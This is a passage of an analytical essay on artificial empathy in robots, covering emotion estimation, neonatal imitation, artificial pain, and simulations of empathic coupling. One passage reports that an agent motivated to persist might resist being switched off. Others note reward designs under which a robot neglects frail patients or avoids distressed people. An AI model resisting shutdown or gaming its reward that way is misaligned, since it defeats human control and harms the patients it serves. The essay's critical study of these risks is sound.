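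This elegant solution gives Asada's scenario a connection between what another person does and the robot's own state, which the arm-waving robot lacks. It also makes the robot depend heavily on its caregiver. If she laughed every time the robot was distressed, the same learning rule would link laughter to distress, and the robot would become distressed whenever it heard someone laugh.

Asada sees this learning as a step from emotional contagion towards affective empathy. Under stricter definitions of empathy, it is still contagion, because the link the robot learns does not represent that the caregiver has an emotional state too, or that the pleasure began with her.

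### Filling in what is missing

People's expressions are often incomplete or contradictory, as when someone cries with joy. In *Imitation of human expressions based on emotion estimation by mental simulation*, Horii, Nagai and Asada (2016) had a robot estimate the emotion behind an expression and then express that emotion itself, without directly copying the face. Horii described a fuller set of such experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Emotion Development and Interaction based on Multimodal Predictive Coding* (2018).

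Horii used recordings of actors performing scripted and improvised scenes with motion-capture markers on their faces and hands. A neural network learned from 634 utterances by three actors, without emotion labels, to compress 950 measurements of face, hands and voice into 50 units. It could also run in reverse, generating expressions from an estimated emotion. Horii then tested the network on 202 utterances by a fourth actor. To score it, he used labels to train a separate classifier to identify happiness, anger, sadness or a neutral state from the 50 units. With face, hands and voice all available, the classifier was correct 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Earlier systems had reached about 65 per cent.

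The network uses simulation when some signals are missing. If the robot can hear someone but not see them, the network estimates the emotion from the voice and simulates the face and hand movements that would usually go with it. It then makes a new estimate from the real voice and the simulated movements. It keeps the new estimate if the combination is more typical of what it has learned, and repeats this up to a hundred times. This is close to predictive coding, since the network uses predicted movements to interpret the voice.

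On average the simulation helped a little with the voice and hardly at all with the face. The averages conceal much larger changes, though:

| Correct answers (%) | Voice only, first estimate | Voice only, after simulation | Face only, first estimate | Face only, after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6.8 | 21.6 | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| Neutral | 48.0 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 28.7 |
| Anger | 55.6 | 84.5 | 50.3 | 19.3 |
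| Sadness | 59.0 | 53.3 | 42.3 | 77.7 |
| Average | 42.3 | 47.8 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Given only a face, the network became much better at recognising sadness and much worse at recognising anger. Horii explains that the procedure favours patterns the network has already learned, and compares this to human preconceptions. The procedure works for people who express themselves much like those in the training data, but it might work badly for a stoical patient.

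Horii also had the humanoid iCub respond to an actor whose face looked surprised or happy although the utterance as a whole was angry. iCub looked surprised when it copied the face directly, but its expression fitted the anger when it used the network's estimate. This was an advantage over mimicry, but the robot had not learned to connect human faces with its own, because Horii had specified which human measurements should control its mouth, eyebrows, speech and hands. The "experience" behind its simulations also came from the actors rather than the robot. Horii had therefore largely assumed an answer to the correspondence problem.

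Another model in the thesis also started with blurred input. In a simulated exchange between an infant and a caregiver, the network received sights, sounds and touches that became more precise as it learned. It distinguished emotions best when the input sharpened gradually and touch had a special role, signalling whether an experience was pleasant or unpleasant. With only sight and sound, the network had trouble telling joy from anger, partly because joyful and angry voices are both intense.

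### Since these experiments

These experiments are now between eight and nineteen years old. In 2021, *Active Inference Through Energy Minimization in Multimodal Affective Human–Robot Interaction* extended Horii's approach by letting the system choose which signal to attend to next when it was uncertain about someone's emotion. The system reached higher accuracy with less information than it did with other methods of choosing signals.

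*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* describes a major shift since then to large language models, which learn to produce empathic replies from huge amounts of text. Learning from text doesn't require a body, so it avoids the correspondence problem. The 2026 review's examples of robots that develop empathy through experience date from 2005 and 2015. The review also reports that robots still struggle to respond to people in real time and in synchrony, which is awkward for Asada because his account of the self begins with synchronisation.

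So language models have become better than these robots at producing empathic responses, without testing the developmental idea. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain may respond very well to a patient who winces, but this doesn't show whether a robot could learn to do the same by matching the wince to something of its own. The best evidence that it could is that infants seem to learn this way.

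### Do newborns imitate?

Pitti writes that imitation is deeply rooted in our genes and that infants imitate from birth. In the late 1970s, Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Infants that young have hardly had time to learn what their own faces look like, so the finding suggested that they have an evolved solution to the correspondence problem.

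Other researchers had trouble confirming that newborns imitate. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* summarises a review by Ray and Heyes of 37 experiments on 17 gestures. Eight gestures gave no support for imitation and another eight gave mixed results, which the reviewers attributed to odd scoring or to side effects of tongue movements. Only sticking out the tongue gave reliably positive results. One reliable gesture is weak evidence for a general ability to imitate, especially if babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting.

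In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) then reported the largest study of neonatal imitation to follow the same infants over time. They showed the infants various gestures at four ages and found that the infants were just as likely to respond with a different gesture as with the matching one. An infant that sticks out its tongue after seeing someone else do so is not imitating if it does so equally often after seeing other gestures.

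Meltzoff and a dozen colleagues reanalysed the data in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* and found evidence that the infants did imitate tongue protrusion. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) examined 42 newborns up to three days old, frame by frame, and reported that they imitated tongue protrusion, head tilts and finger gestures. After an early phase of responses, the newborns also began to suppress movements that were similar to the one they were shown but did not match it. If this finding holds up, it is hard to explain as excitement alone.

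In *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021), Davis, Redshaw and colleagues pooled 336 results from 33 samples of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.96. But results varied greatly between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. Much of the variation was explained by which research group had done the study. Either some groups know how to elicit imitation in ways that nobody has written down, or their choices in running and scoring experiments have inflated the effect. We can't tell which from the average alone, so newborn imitation is too uncertain for the argument about robots to rely on it heavily.

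### Where mirror neurons come from

The mirror neuron system is the other biological support for the scenario. It matches actions a person sees with actions they perform, and Asada thinks this matching is fairly hardwired in humans, or at least works very early in life. Pitti cites research that traces our empathy, our understanding of other minds and even our language back to mirror neurons.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that mirror neurons get their matching properties from ordinary learning. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* explains that the neurons that respond to the sight of an action start out with no systematic connection to those that produce it. The connection strengthens each time infants see and perform the same action at about the same time, which happens often because infants watch their own hands and adults imitate them. Heyes, Caroline Catmur and others add that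 training can change the system radically. If people repeatedly make one movement while watching a different one, the usual match can weaken or even reverse, which would be strange if the system's purpose were to understand others. They also point out that mirror neurons do not consistently respond to the goals of actions.

This criticism does little to weaken the robot experiments. Heyes's mechanism is much the same as the Hebbian rule used to train the robots, and Nagai and colleagues started from a theory like hers. They objected only that it used sensory signals so simple that a learner could not tell itself from others, which is why they added the blur. If mirror neurons are learned, designers do not have to discover and copy an innate module, and Pitti can drop his claim about genes without giving up his proposal.

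If robots have to learn from experience to match other people's expressions, that is a bigger problem for Asada's scenario, which treats mimicry and emotional contagion as the automatic foundation for social skills. A robot would need a lot of contact with people who reliably imitate it before it could catch an emotion by copying a face. If people respond to it in some other way, it will learn something other than matching.

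The case that imitation helps a robot understand others also gets weaker. A robot may activate its own command for reaching when it sees someone reach, but if this matching does not reliably capture goals, the robot needs another way to work out what the person wants. It would then have to learn which people are like itself, and in which movements, while remaining open to evidence that they are not.

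None of these experiments measured how a robot treated anyone. Kawai and colleagues measured the strength of links, Watanabe's robot responded to one expression with another, and Horii counted correct labels. A hospital robot with all these abilities could be holding a patient who winces, match the wince to a movement of its own, enter the state it associates with wincing, and wince too. But it would have no reason to loosen its grip unless it both tried to get out of that state and could tell that the patient was in it too.

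## Must a robot feel pain to understand another's pain?

Asada tries to supply the missing reason with pain, a state that an animal tries to end. His argument for starting with pain draws on how the human nervous system handles it and on a 2004 brain-scanning experiment.

### The two parts of pain

Someone who hits their thumb with a hammer feels where it hurts, how much and in what way. They also badly want the pain to stop. Asada's 2019 article explains that the nervous system processes these sensory and affective parts of pain along different routes. The sensory information goes to the somatosensory cortex, which also processes ordinary touch. The affective part, which makes pain unpleasant and motivates a response, involves the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

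In the 2004 experiment, Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers who sometimes received a painful stimulus and sometimes saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. Parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases, and more strongly in people who scored higher on empathy. The sensory regions responded only to the volunteers' own pain.

This fits Asada's proposal. When a child in the nursery falls on her knee, the robot does not need to feel anything in its own knee. It only has to share how unpleasant the fall was, so an engineer can reserve the sensory route for the robot's own skin and let other people's injuries trigger the affective route. But the volunteers responded to a signal because they knew what it meant. They had no face to copy, whereas Asada's robot is supposed to catch feelings by copying.

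Later research has also made the division between the sensory and emotional parts of pain less clear. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment by Loggia and colleagues in which watching an actor receive painful heat made people's own heat pain more intense as well as more unpleasant. The effect was stronger in people who had a positive attitude to the actor. IASP, the international association of pain researchers, cites a 2009 study by Osborn and Derbyshire in which some people who observed injuries showed activity in sensory as well as emotional pain regions. These findings are compatible with Asada's plan, which doesn't require the sensory part to be inactive.

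### From the robot's knee to the child's

Asada drew two block diagrams of the robot's pain system. The first shows the robot alone, responding to its own injuries. It has one kind of touch receptor for ordinary contact and another, called a nociceptor, for contact that might do damage. Both send signals to the sensory part of the system, but only the nociceptor also sends them to the affective part, which sets the robot's emotional state. The robot stores what it saw when it got hurt, and learns to pull away or rub the injured spot.

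Rubbing eases people's pain because signals from ordinary touch partly block pain signals on their way to the brain, at what Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall called the gate in the spinal cord. Asada copies this with negative feedback, so when the robot rubs its knee, the touch signal reduces the pain signal. This built-in pain relief rewards the robot for rubbing.

The second diagram adds a mirror neuron system, which connects the sight of someone else's injury to the affective part. That part now estimates the other person's emotional state as well as forming the robot's own. The robot uses the estimate and its memories to learn how to help.

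The robot needs abilities in the second diagram that it didn't need in the first. When it rubs the child's knee, its own gate receives no touch signal from the place that hurts. It can tell that rubbing worked only by seeing her calm down, so it has to learn from her reactions rather than from its own relief. It also needs the self-other distinction. Without it, a robot that had learned the first lesson perfectly might respond to her fall by rubbing its own knee.

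### Sensors, skin and reflexes

The hardware for the first diagram is much further along than the hardware for the second. The touch sensor from Asada's group is a soft silicone cylinder containing a disk of rubber filled with iron particles. The disk sits above four flat coils on a flexible circuit board. Pressing the silicone moves the disk, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a much sharper rise in force than a rubbing finger does. Somebody still has to decide how sharp a rise counts as painful. The robot cannot learn this from experience, because the decision determines which of its experiences are bad.

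For this work, the group uses Affetto, the child robot from the imitation experiments. Osaka University's *Researchers in Japan Make Android Child's Face Strikingly More Expressive* (2018) describes how engineers measured and adjusted the way its artificial skin moves to give it finer control over smiles and frowns. Asada then reported at a conference in Seattle that his team had connected touch sensors to the robot. According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain*, Affetto's system can convert a painful thump into an emotional facial expression. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes Asada as saying that skin sensors help Affetto avoid "pain", a word he himself put in quotation marks.

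Other engineers want robots to react to harmful contact and have no interest in empathy. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, simulated a skin two centimetres thick with three layers of artificial neurons. The deeper an object pushes in, the more neurons fire, and the model also registers the object's speed, the pressure and whether the contact keeps repeating. The controller sorts the result into four classes:

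- No pain: the robot compensates for the disturbance and carries on with its task.
- Light pain: it retracts smoothly until the contact is over, then comes back.
- Moderate pain: it retracts faster and further.
- Severe pain: it stops resisting and only holds up its own weight, because moving might make the damage worse.

Kuehn and Haddadin tested their approach on a real robot arm with a fingertip sensor. Despite their paper's title, they state that they are modelling the signals that can lead to pain and leaving aside the emotional experience.

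Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial arm with ten pressure pads and converted each touch into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain stays at zero until the pressure has risen by 6 hectopascals, then increases linearly to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and linearly again to 1 at 20. They took the 0.35 from measurements of human reflexes, but found the pressure thresholds by trial and error on this robot.

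Fifteen people then played a touching game with the arm and compared three ways of withdrawing. One imitated human reflexes and varied with the place and strength of the touch. Another moved the touched pad straight away from the finger. The simplest made the same movement for any touch above the threshold, regardless of its place or strength. Participants most often picked the simplest reflex as the safest, most natural and most human-like, although in some postures it could push the touched pad towards them. It led by only one or two votes on naturalness and human-likeness. The rankings are uncertain with so few participants, but they suggest that people judge a robot's reaction largely by whether they can predict it. If so, the impression that a robot is in pain is a poor guide to what is happening inside it.

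### A wince and a feeling

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made a similar point about Affetto. He told Science News that a robot with pain sensors is like one that smiles when you talk to it, "a device for communication of the machine to a human". He called this interesting, but thought it was different from a robot designed to compute some sort of internal experience.

The objection is right about a robot whose facial expression is simply wired to a sensor, because engineers could make the same blow produce a smile without changing anything else in the robot. It is less clearly right about the system in Asada's diagrams, where the pain signal also determines what the robot remembers and which actions it repeats. If engineers replaced that signal with a pleasant one, the robot would start trying to get hit. The full design would therefore give the robot a motive, which goes beyond communication,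 but would still leave open whether it felt anything.

Asada's hypothesis tends to conflate feeling pain with being aware of another's pain. In *The Making of Imago Hominis*, Yue (2022) objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence that a robot with an implanted nervous system would do either. Both criticisms are fair, but the two claims need different evidence. An experimenter could test whether the robot is aware of others' suffering by checking whether it detects injuries it has not encountered before, but there is no agreed test for whether it feels pain.

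### A body with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start with self-preservation rather than pain sensors. They argue that an intelligent machine should have the goal of keeping itself going, as living things do, and that in organisms with minds, feelings express how well they are doing at this. Today's robots have no use for feelings because people keep them charged, cool and in one piece. Man and Damasio would rather build a robot from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could detect a cut that threatened its insides, repair it, and learn which events put it in danger, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains.

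Pain would then matter to the robot because damage would matter to it. This explains motivation better than a threshold on a pressure sensor does, but it doesn't obviously show that the robot would feel anything. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* points out that a Roomba vacuum cleaner already restores its homeostasis when it returns to its charger, and few people worry that it feels hunger. Man and Damasio write cautiously of "equivalents to feeling".

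A robot that looks after itself has no evident reason to look after anyone else. To give it one, Man and Damasio propose an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others, which they expect to produce ethical behaviour. They say elsewhere that the robot's basic values would be discovered rather than designed. But the ethical behaviour would depend mostly on the link, which sounds very much like something a designer puts in.

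Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue that linking empathy to vulnerability in AI is urgent. They think most artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on recognising feelings or performing the right response, and a sociopath can do both. In their view, only an "artificially vulnerable" AI with full empathy would be safe. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable) describes how this might work. The machine would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance, and undesired actions would upset the balance. This amounts to a reward function written by whoever decides which actions are undesired. In the simulations in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), vulnerable agents helped each other only when the researchers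 had coupled their internal states.

A more ambitious version tries to do without an installed link. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) begin with an agent whose body can break beyond repair. To avoid this, the agent keeps its options open. They measure these options as empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. If a robot can reliably bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is two bits. If it is broken, every action has the same outcome and its empowerment is zero. Other agents can widen or narrow these options, so over a long enough period the agent benefits from keeping those agents in good condition. It may also come to treat agents that reliably coordinate with it as part of itself.

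This might explain why a robot would take care of its engineers, but it works much less well for patients. A delirious man in a hospital bed adds very little to what the robot can do and is about the least predictable partner it could have, so the argument gives the robot the least reason to care for the person who most needs it. Christov-Moore and colleagues do write that the pathway leads only "potentially" to care for others. They also acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off, and reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. That may be true, but a hospital would want to be able to switch off either kind.

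### People who have never felt pain

All these proposals assume that a creature needs some experience of harm to understand harm in others. Researchers can test part of this assumption by studying people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition. These people have never felt physical pain, usually because the nerve fibres that should carry it do not work.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tests. The patients first rated how much imaginary events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings of other people's pain did not differ from those of the comparison group. They were also about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. They then watched clips of accidents,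 including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar, in which the victims' faces could not be seen and no cries could be heard. The patients rated the pain in these clips lower and less consistently than the comparison group did, and reacted with less distress.

How much pain a patient saw in others depended strongly on how empathic the patient was in general. There was no such relationship among people who feel pain normally, presumably because a bad fall looks painful to them however empathic they are.

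Danziger's team later scanned thirteen such patients and thirteen other people as they looked at injuries and pained faces. According to Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Singer and colleagues had found activity in much the same areas. This activity may reflect how upsetting the sight is, and does not show that observers are replaying their own pain. Empathy scores correlated with activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective, but only in the patients. In *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger told Science News that this kind of empathy is "far from automatic", and the patients may have been drawing on emotional pain they had felt.

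People who can feel pain probably still draw on their own pain to understand another's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that people's brains responded less to others' pain when hypnosis dulled their own. It also notes that the brains of patients born without pain may have developed differently to compensate.

So a person can understand another's pain without having felt any physical pain, and Asada's first step is not strictly necessary. But this does not show that a robot could understand pain without any bad states at all. The patients had felt grief, fear and loneliness, and had spent their lives among people who talked about pain. A robot without a pain system might have only what people say about pain to draw on.

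The patients did well when someone's face showed pain or when a situation was described to them, but badly when they had to judge from the event itself that it must hurt. A hospital robot could have the same difficulty with a stoical patient, or one whose face is paralysed after a stroke. A robot with its own pain might do better here, though still not with shingles. It would probably learn more from medical records of which injuries hurt, and how much. But that knowledge might not be enough, because the patients had the right knowledge in words and still underrated what they saw. Engineers would have to make sure that the robot applied its knowledge of falls when it saw someone fall.

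### Building something that can suffer

If a robot can understand another's pain without feeling pain itself, there is a strong moral reason not to make it capable of feeling pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, and has bad states that it cannot help experiencing as real and as its own. Nobody has a theory good enough to tell when a machine meets these conditions. Software is also easy to copy, so one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale.

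Asada's programme comes close to what Metzinger wants to forbid. It aims to give a robot pain and a developing sense of self, and the 2019 article's title refers to "the conscious mind of robots". A robot that learns from its injuries would also have to get hurt repeatedly, quite possibly in thousands of training runs.

One reply is that a functional signal may be enough, one that has the same effect as pain without being felt, like the punishments for Turing's child machine. Babayeva and colleagues describe their system as detecting potentially damaging contact "rather than subjective pain", and its arm still pulls away. The reply is convincing for reflexes like these.

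The claim that a robot can have a pain signal without suffering becomes less convincing as the signal does more. In Asada's full design, pain would shape the robot's memory, mood and idea of itself. Many philosophers think that a state is conscious because of what it does in the system as a whole. If they are right, engineers who copied everything pain does would also copy the suffering. Those who think consciousness requires a living body would worry less about Asada's robot, and might worry more about the one that Man and Damasio propose.

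A cautious designer would give the robot only as much of a pain system as its job requires. A robot that lifts patients might need withdrawal reflexes to protect itself, a good detector of human pain, and a penalty whenever the detector responds. None of these requires the robot to feel pain. The penalty does bring back the problem with the earlier reward function, which led the robot to leave the frailest patients in bed all day, but a robot that really shared their pain might do the same.

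## Does sharing another's distress make an agent help?

An agent that shares another's distress may or may not act to relieve it. This is easier to study in simulation than in a hospital, because researchers can give a simulated agent one ability, withhold another, and see whether it still helps.

Yoshida and Man (2025) ran the cleanest experiment of this sort in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which extends their earlier study of agents with coupled internal states.

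### One agent has all the food

Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh share food when only one of them has any. In Yoshida and Man's simulated version, a "possessor" has food and a "partner" has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each time step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy high. The partner cannot act. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

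The possessor learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward whenever its "drive" falls, where the drive measures how far its internal state is from where it should be. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- None: the possessor observes only its own energy, and its drive depends only on that.
- Cognitive empathy: it also observes the partner's energy, but its drive still depends only on its own.
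- Affective empathy: the partner's energy affects the possessor's drive, but the possessor cannot observe it.
- Full empathy: the possessor observes the partner's energy, and its drive depends on it.

With no empathy, the possessor rarely passed any food, and the runs stayed short no matter how long it trained. Observing the partner's energy made almost no difference. In the other two conditions, the possessor learned to keep both agents fed. With affective empathy it passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, while with full empathy it did so mainly when the partner was low on energy.

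Under the stricter definition, the possessor in the affective condition has only emotional contagion, because it has no information about where the rise in its drive came from. Asada expects contagion to be a poor guide to what another needs, and the overfeeding fits this well. The possessor started helping at the right time only when it could also tell whose need it was.

### The weight on the partner's need

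In the affective and full conditions, the possessor tries to keep down a combined drive:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The weight w sets how much the partner's state counts, and Yoshida and Man chose 0.5. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low.

Suppose the partner's energy is low and the possessor's is high. If the possessor eats, it is sure to stay high and the partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the partner recovers, but the possessor has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. The better choice is the one with the lower total:

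| | Possessor's own expected drive | Partner's drive | Total with w = 0 | Total with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The possessor does better by eating the food when w is zero, and much better by passing it when w is 0.5. The two choices break even when w is about 0.1, because passing spares the partner a certain loss and exposes the possessor to a one-in-ten chance of the same loss. If both agents are hungry, the break-even point rises to 1, so a possessor with a w of 0.5 feeds itself first. A negative w would make the partner's hunger rewarding, but in this game a spiteful possessor would be indistinguishable from a selfish one, since both would always eat.

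These calculations cover only the next step. The simulated agents learned to maximise reward over many steps, so their actual break-even point may differ somewhat.

The sums also make the failure of cognitive empathy look less surprising. The possessor's reward didn't depend on what happened to the partner, so information about the partner was of no use to the possessor. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always best for the possessor's own homeostasis, and the simulation mostly confirms this.

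In another experiment, two agents move around a two-dimensional field, collect food and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally put a healthy agent in that position. Each agent therefore has a selfish reason to keep the other alive, but agents without coupling still did not learn to help.

This result is only weak evidence against the idea that vulnerable agents will come to look after those they depend on. Each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step and valued a reward 100 steps away at little more than a third of an immediate one, so it had almost no reason to plan for an accident. Yoshida and Man also trained separate agents for each simulated world, so they did not test whether an agent that had learned to share in one would help in another.

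### Reading need from an expression

In these first experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then made the possessor infer that level from the partner's expression. In place of a face, each agent displays five numbers, which a fixed neural network computes from the agent's internal state. Both agents have the same network.

The possessor learns to reverse this process by practising on itself. It observes its own expression, guesses the internal state behind it, compares the guess with its actual state, and adjusts. Once it can decode its own expressions, it applies the same decoder to its partner's, so it needs no examples of what the partner feels. This is a simple version of Meltzoff's "like me" inference.

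Yoshida and Man tested this in a corridor with five positions. The possessor has to fetch food from one end and carry it to the partner, who cannot leave the other. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with a trained decoder and with one that the researchers left in its random initial state:

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor only infers the partner's need | 342 | 295 |
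| The inferred need affects its drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

In one variant, the possessor saw the partner's raw expression instead of the decoded need and had no coupling. The pair lasted 356 steps. An agent in the corridor uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies one unit below its set point, so an agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The possessors that could only read their partners were therefore probably letting them starve.

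Coupling made by far the largest difference. The further gain from adding observation is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (2,147 ± 558 without it and 2,812 ± 368 with it). An untrained decoder gave the possessor an essentially arbitrary reading of the partner, yet pairs with coupling still survived much longer than those without. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and call for more experiments. Perhaps even a distorted reading changes when the partner eats, which would give the possessor a signal it could use.

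This kind of learning would be harder for a hospital robot. The possessor sees its own expression in the same form as its partner's, so it doesn't have to work out how the two correspond, and because the agents share a network, the same expression always means the same need. A stoical patient's expression doesn't reliably show how much help the patient needs. If the robot has a rubber face, its expressions also differ from the patient's in both form and meaning.

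The possessor in the simulated world also cannot look away from its partner or leave, so feeding the partner is the only way to relieve that part of its drive. A hospital robot with the same drive could get relief by avoiding the rooms where people groan. In these simulated worlds, distress and need are the same thing, whereas the physiotherapy patient is distressed by something he needs.

### Relief as a reward

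Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling as a term in an equation. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) builds the coupling from a spiking neural network, whose simulated neurons communicate in brief pulses as real ones do.

Separate groups of neurons represent the agent's emotion, its mirror neuron system, and what it perceives. When the agent runs into danger, its emotion neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red. The mirror and perception neurons fire shortly afterwards, and the connections between the groups strengthen. Later, the sight of another agent turning red activates the same perception neurons, and through them the agent's own emotion neurons. The emotion neurons suppress a group of dopamine neurons, so dopamine rises when the bad state ends. The model treats this rise as a reward, even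 if the danger was another agent's.

In the rescue experiment, an agent on a grid earned 10 points for reaching its goal and lost one point for every step. A second agent sometimes got into danger, and the first could rescue it by going to a different square. With full empathy, the first agent turned back for the rescue when it had almost reached its goal. It carried on toward its goal when it had no empathy, even when the goal was four squares away and the rescue square was two squares away.

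Zhao and colleagues varied the level of empathy by inhibiting some of the emotion neurons, and measured it by how much these neurons still fired. At an empathy level of 95 per cent, the trained agent helped in every episode. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 45 per cent in three to six. Below about 20 per cent it hardly ever helped. Agents with intermediate levels helped when the rescue square was close but tended not to when it was far away.

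People who score higher on empathy also give more weight to others in experiments, and Zhao and colleagues note that their model matches this finding. This is weak evidence that the model works as people do, because the empathy level largely controls how much reward the agent gets for another's relief. Almost any agent will help more if it gets more reward for helping.

Their second experiment was a game in which three agents shared a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points and took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Agents with full empathy cleared 8.5 drifts on average, and agents with none cleared 0.3. But an ordinary reinforcement learner without empathy cleared 4.3, so a lack of empathy can't fully explain why the model's unempathic agents cleared so few. An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points, so even a selfish agent has a reason to do it if nobody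 else will. Agents that learned from the group's average reward are a fairer comparison, and they cleared 6.7.

The third experiment used two Nao robots. The first learned to associate having its arm forcibly bent with a "pain" state. When an experimenter bent the second robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" The rescue consisted only of this call. The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly to the first robot, so it did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

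Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier work for imposing ethical rules from outside, because such rules are hard to extend to new situations. Yet they give their own agent a duty, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress", and increase the weight of the empathic reward so that helping takes priority over the agent's task. Their design is therefore a hybrid, in which the agent learned to recognise distress and reach the rescue square, but the designers decided that rescue comes first.

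### A rescue by accident

An experiment from the same laboratory shows that counting rescues can be misleading. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its task from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly. It can smash vats along the way, and one of them may contain a person.

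An agent with no empathy rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time when the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, but only because it was clearing its path. When the vat was off to one side, the agent never rescued the person. Adding an empathy term to the reward raised the rescue rate in that second layout to 99.8 per cent.

A hospital that tested a robot only on its usual ward could mistake such an accident for a motive.

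### Helping without sharing distress

A robot can also help when its reward doesn't depend on anyone's distress. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed in a 2016 paper that infants start helping at 14 months to reduce their prediction errors. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Computational Intelligence (2017), reports that both real and simulated robots produced helping behaviour in this way.

The group had reasons for looking beyond empathy. In *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014) cite an experiment in which 18-month-olds helped spherical objects with no human-like body achieve their goals. It is hard to see how the infants could have copied an expression from these objects. They also cite evidence that some autistic children, whom they describe as having varying difficulties with empathy, fetched out-of-reach objects for people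 almost as effectively as other children.

Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, sets out the mechanism:

1. The robot performs actions and counts how often one step follows another. After reaching for a ball, for example, it usually grasps the ball.
2. When it sees a person perform the first step, it predicts the most likely next one.
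3. If the next step does not come within the usual time, the prediction error grows.
4. When the error passes a threshold, the robot performs the missing step itself.

Baraglia tested this on the humanoid iCub, which first learned to push a toy car and to cover a marker with its hand. Five people then reached for one of these objects without completing the action. Over ten trials, iCub completed the push 80 per cent of the time and always covered the marker, after a delay of about five seconds.

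The robot had no intention of helping, as Baraglia acknowledges. It didn't distinguish other people's goals from its own, so it treated their unfinished actions as ones to complete. If someone reaches for a mug, the robot may grasp the mug and keep it, which removes the error but leaves the person without a drink. In the 2014 simulations, even the most experienced version of the system acted in 55 per cent of cases but helped in only 19 per cent. In most of the failures, it predicted a step that would not have helped.

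Baraglia suggests that the robot could predict outcomes instead of actions, such as the mug ending up in the person's hand. This would make it more useful, but it would still act regardless of whether the outcome was good for anyone. For example, if the toddler in the kitchen reached for the hot pan and couldn't get it, the robot might hand it down.

The hypothesis may nevertheless be right about infants. If so, some early helping has less to do with concern for others than it appears to, and roboticists who appeal to helpful toddlers have weaker evidence that shared feeling comes first. Although Asada co-authored the hypothesis, it also fits awkwardly with his own scenario, because it produces help before the robot can tell itself from others.

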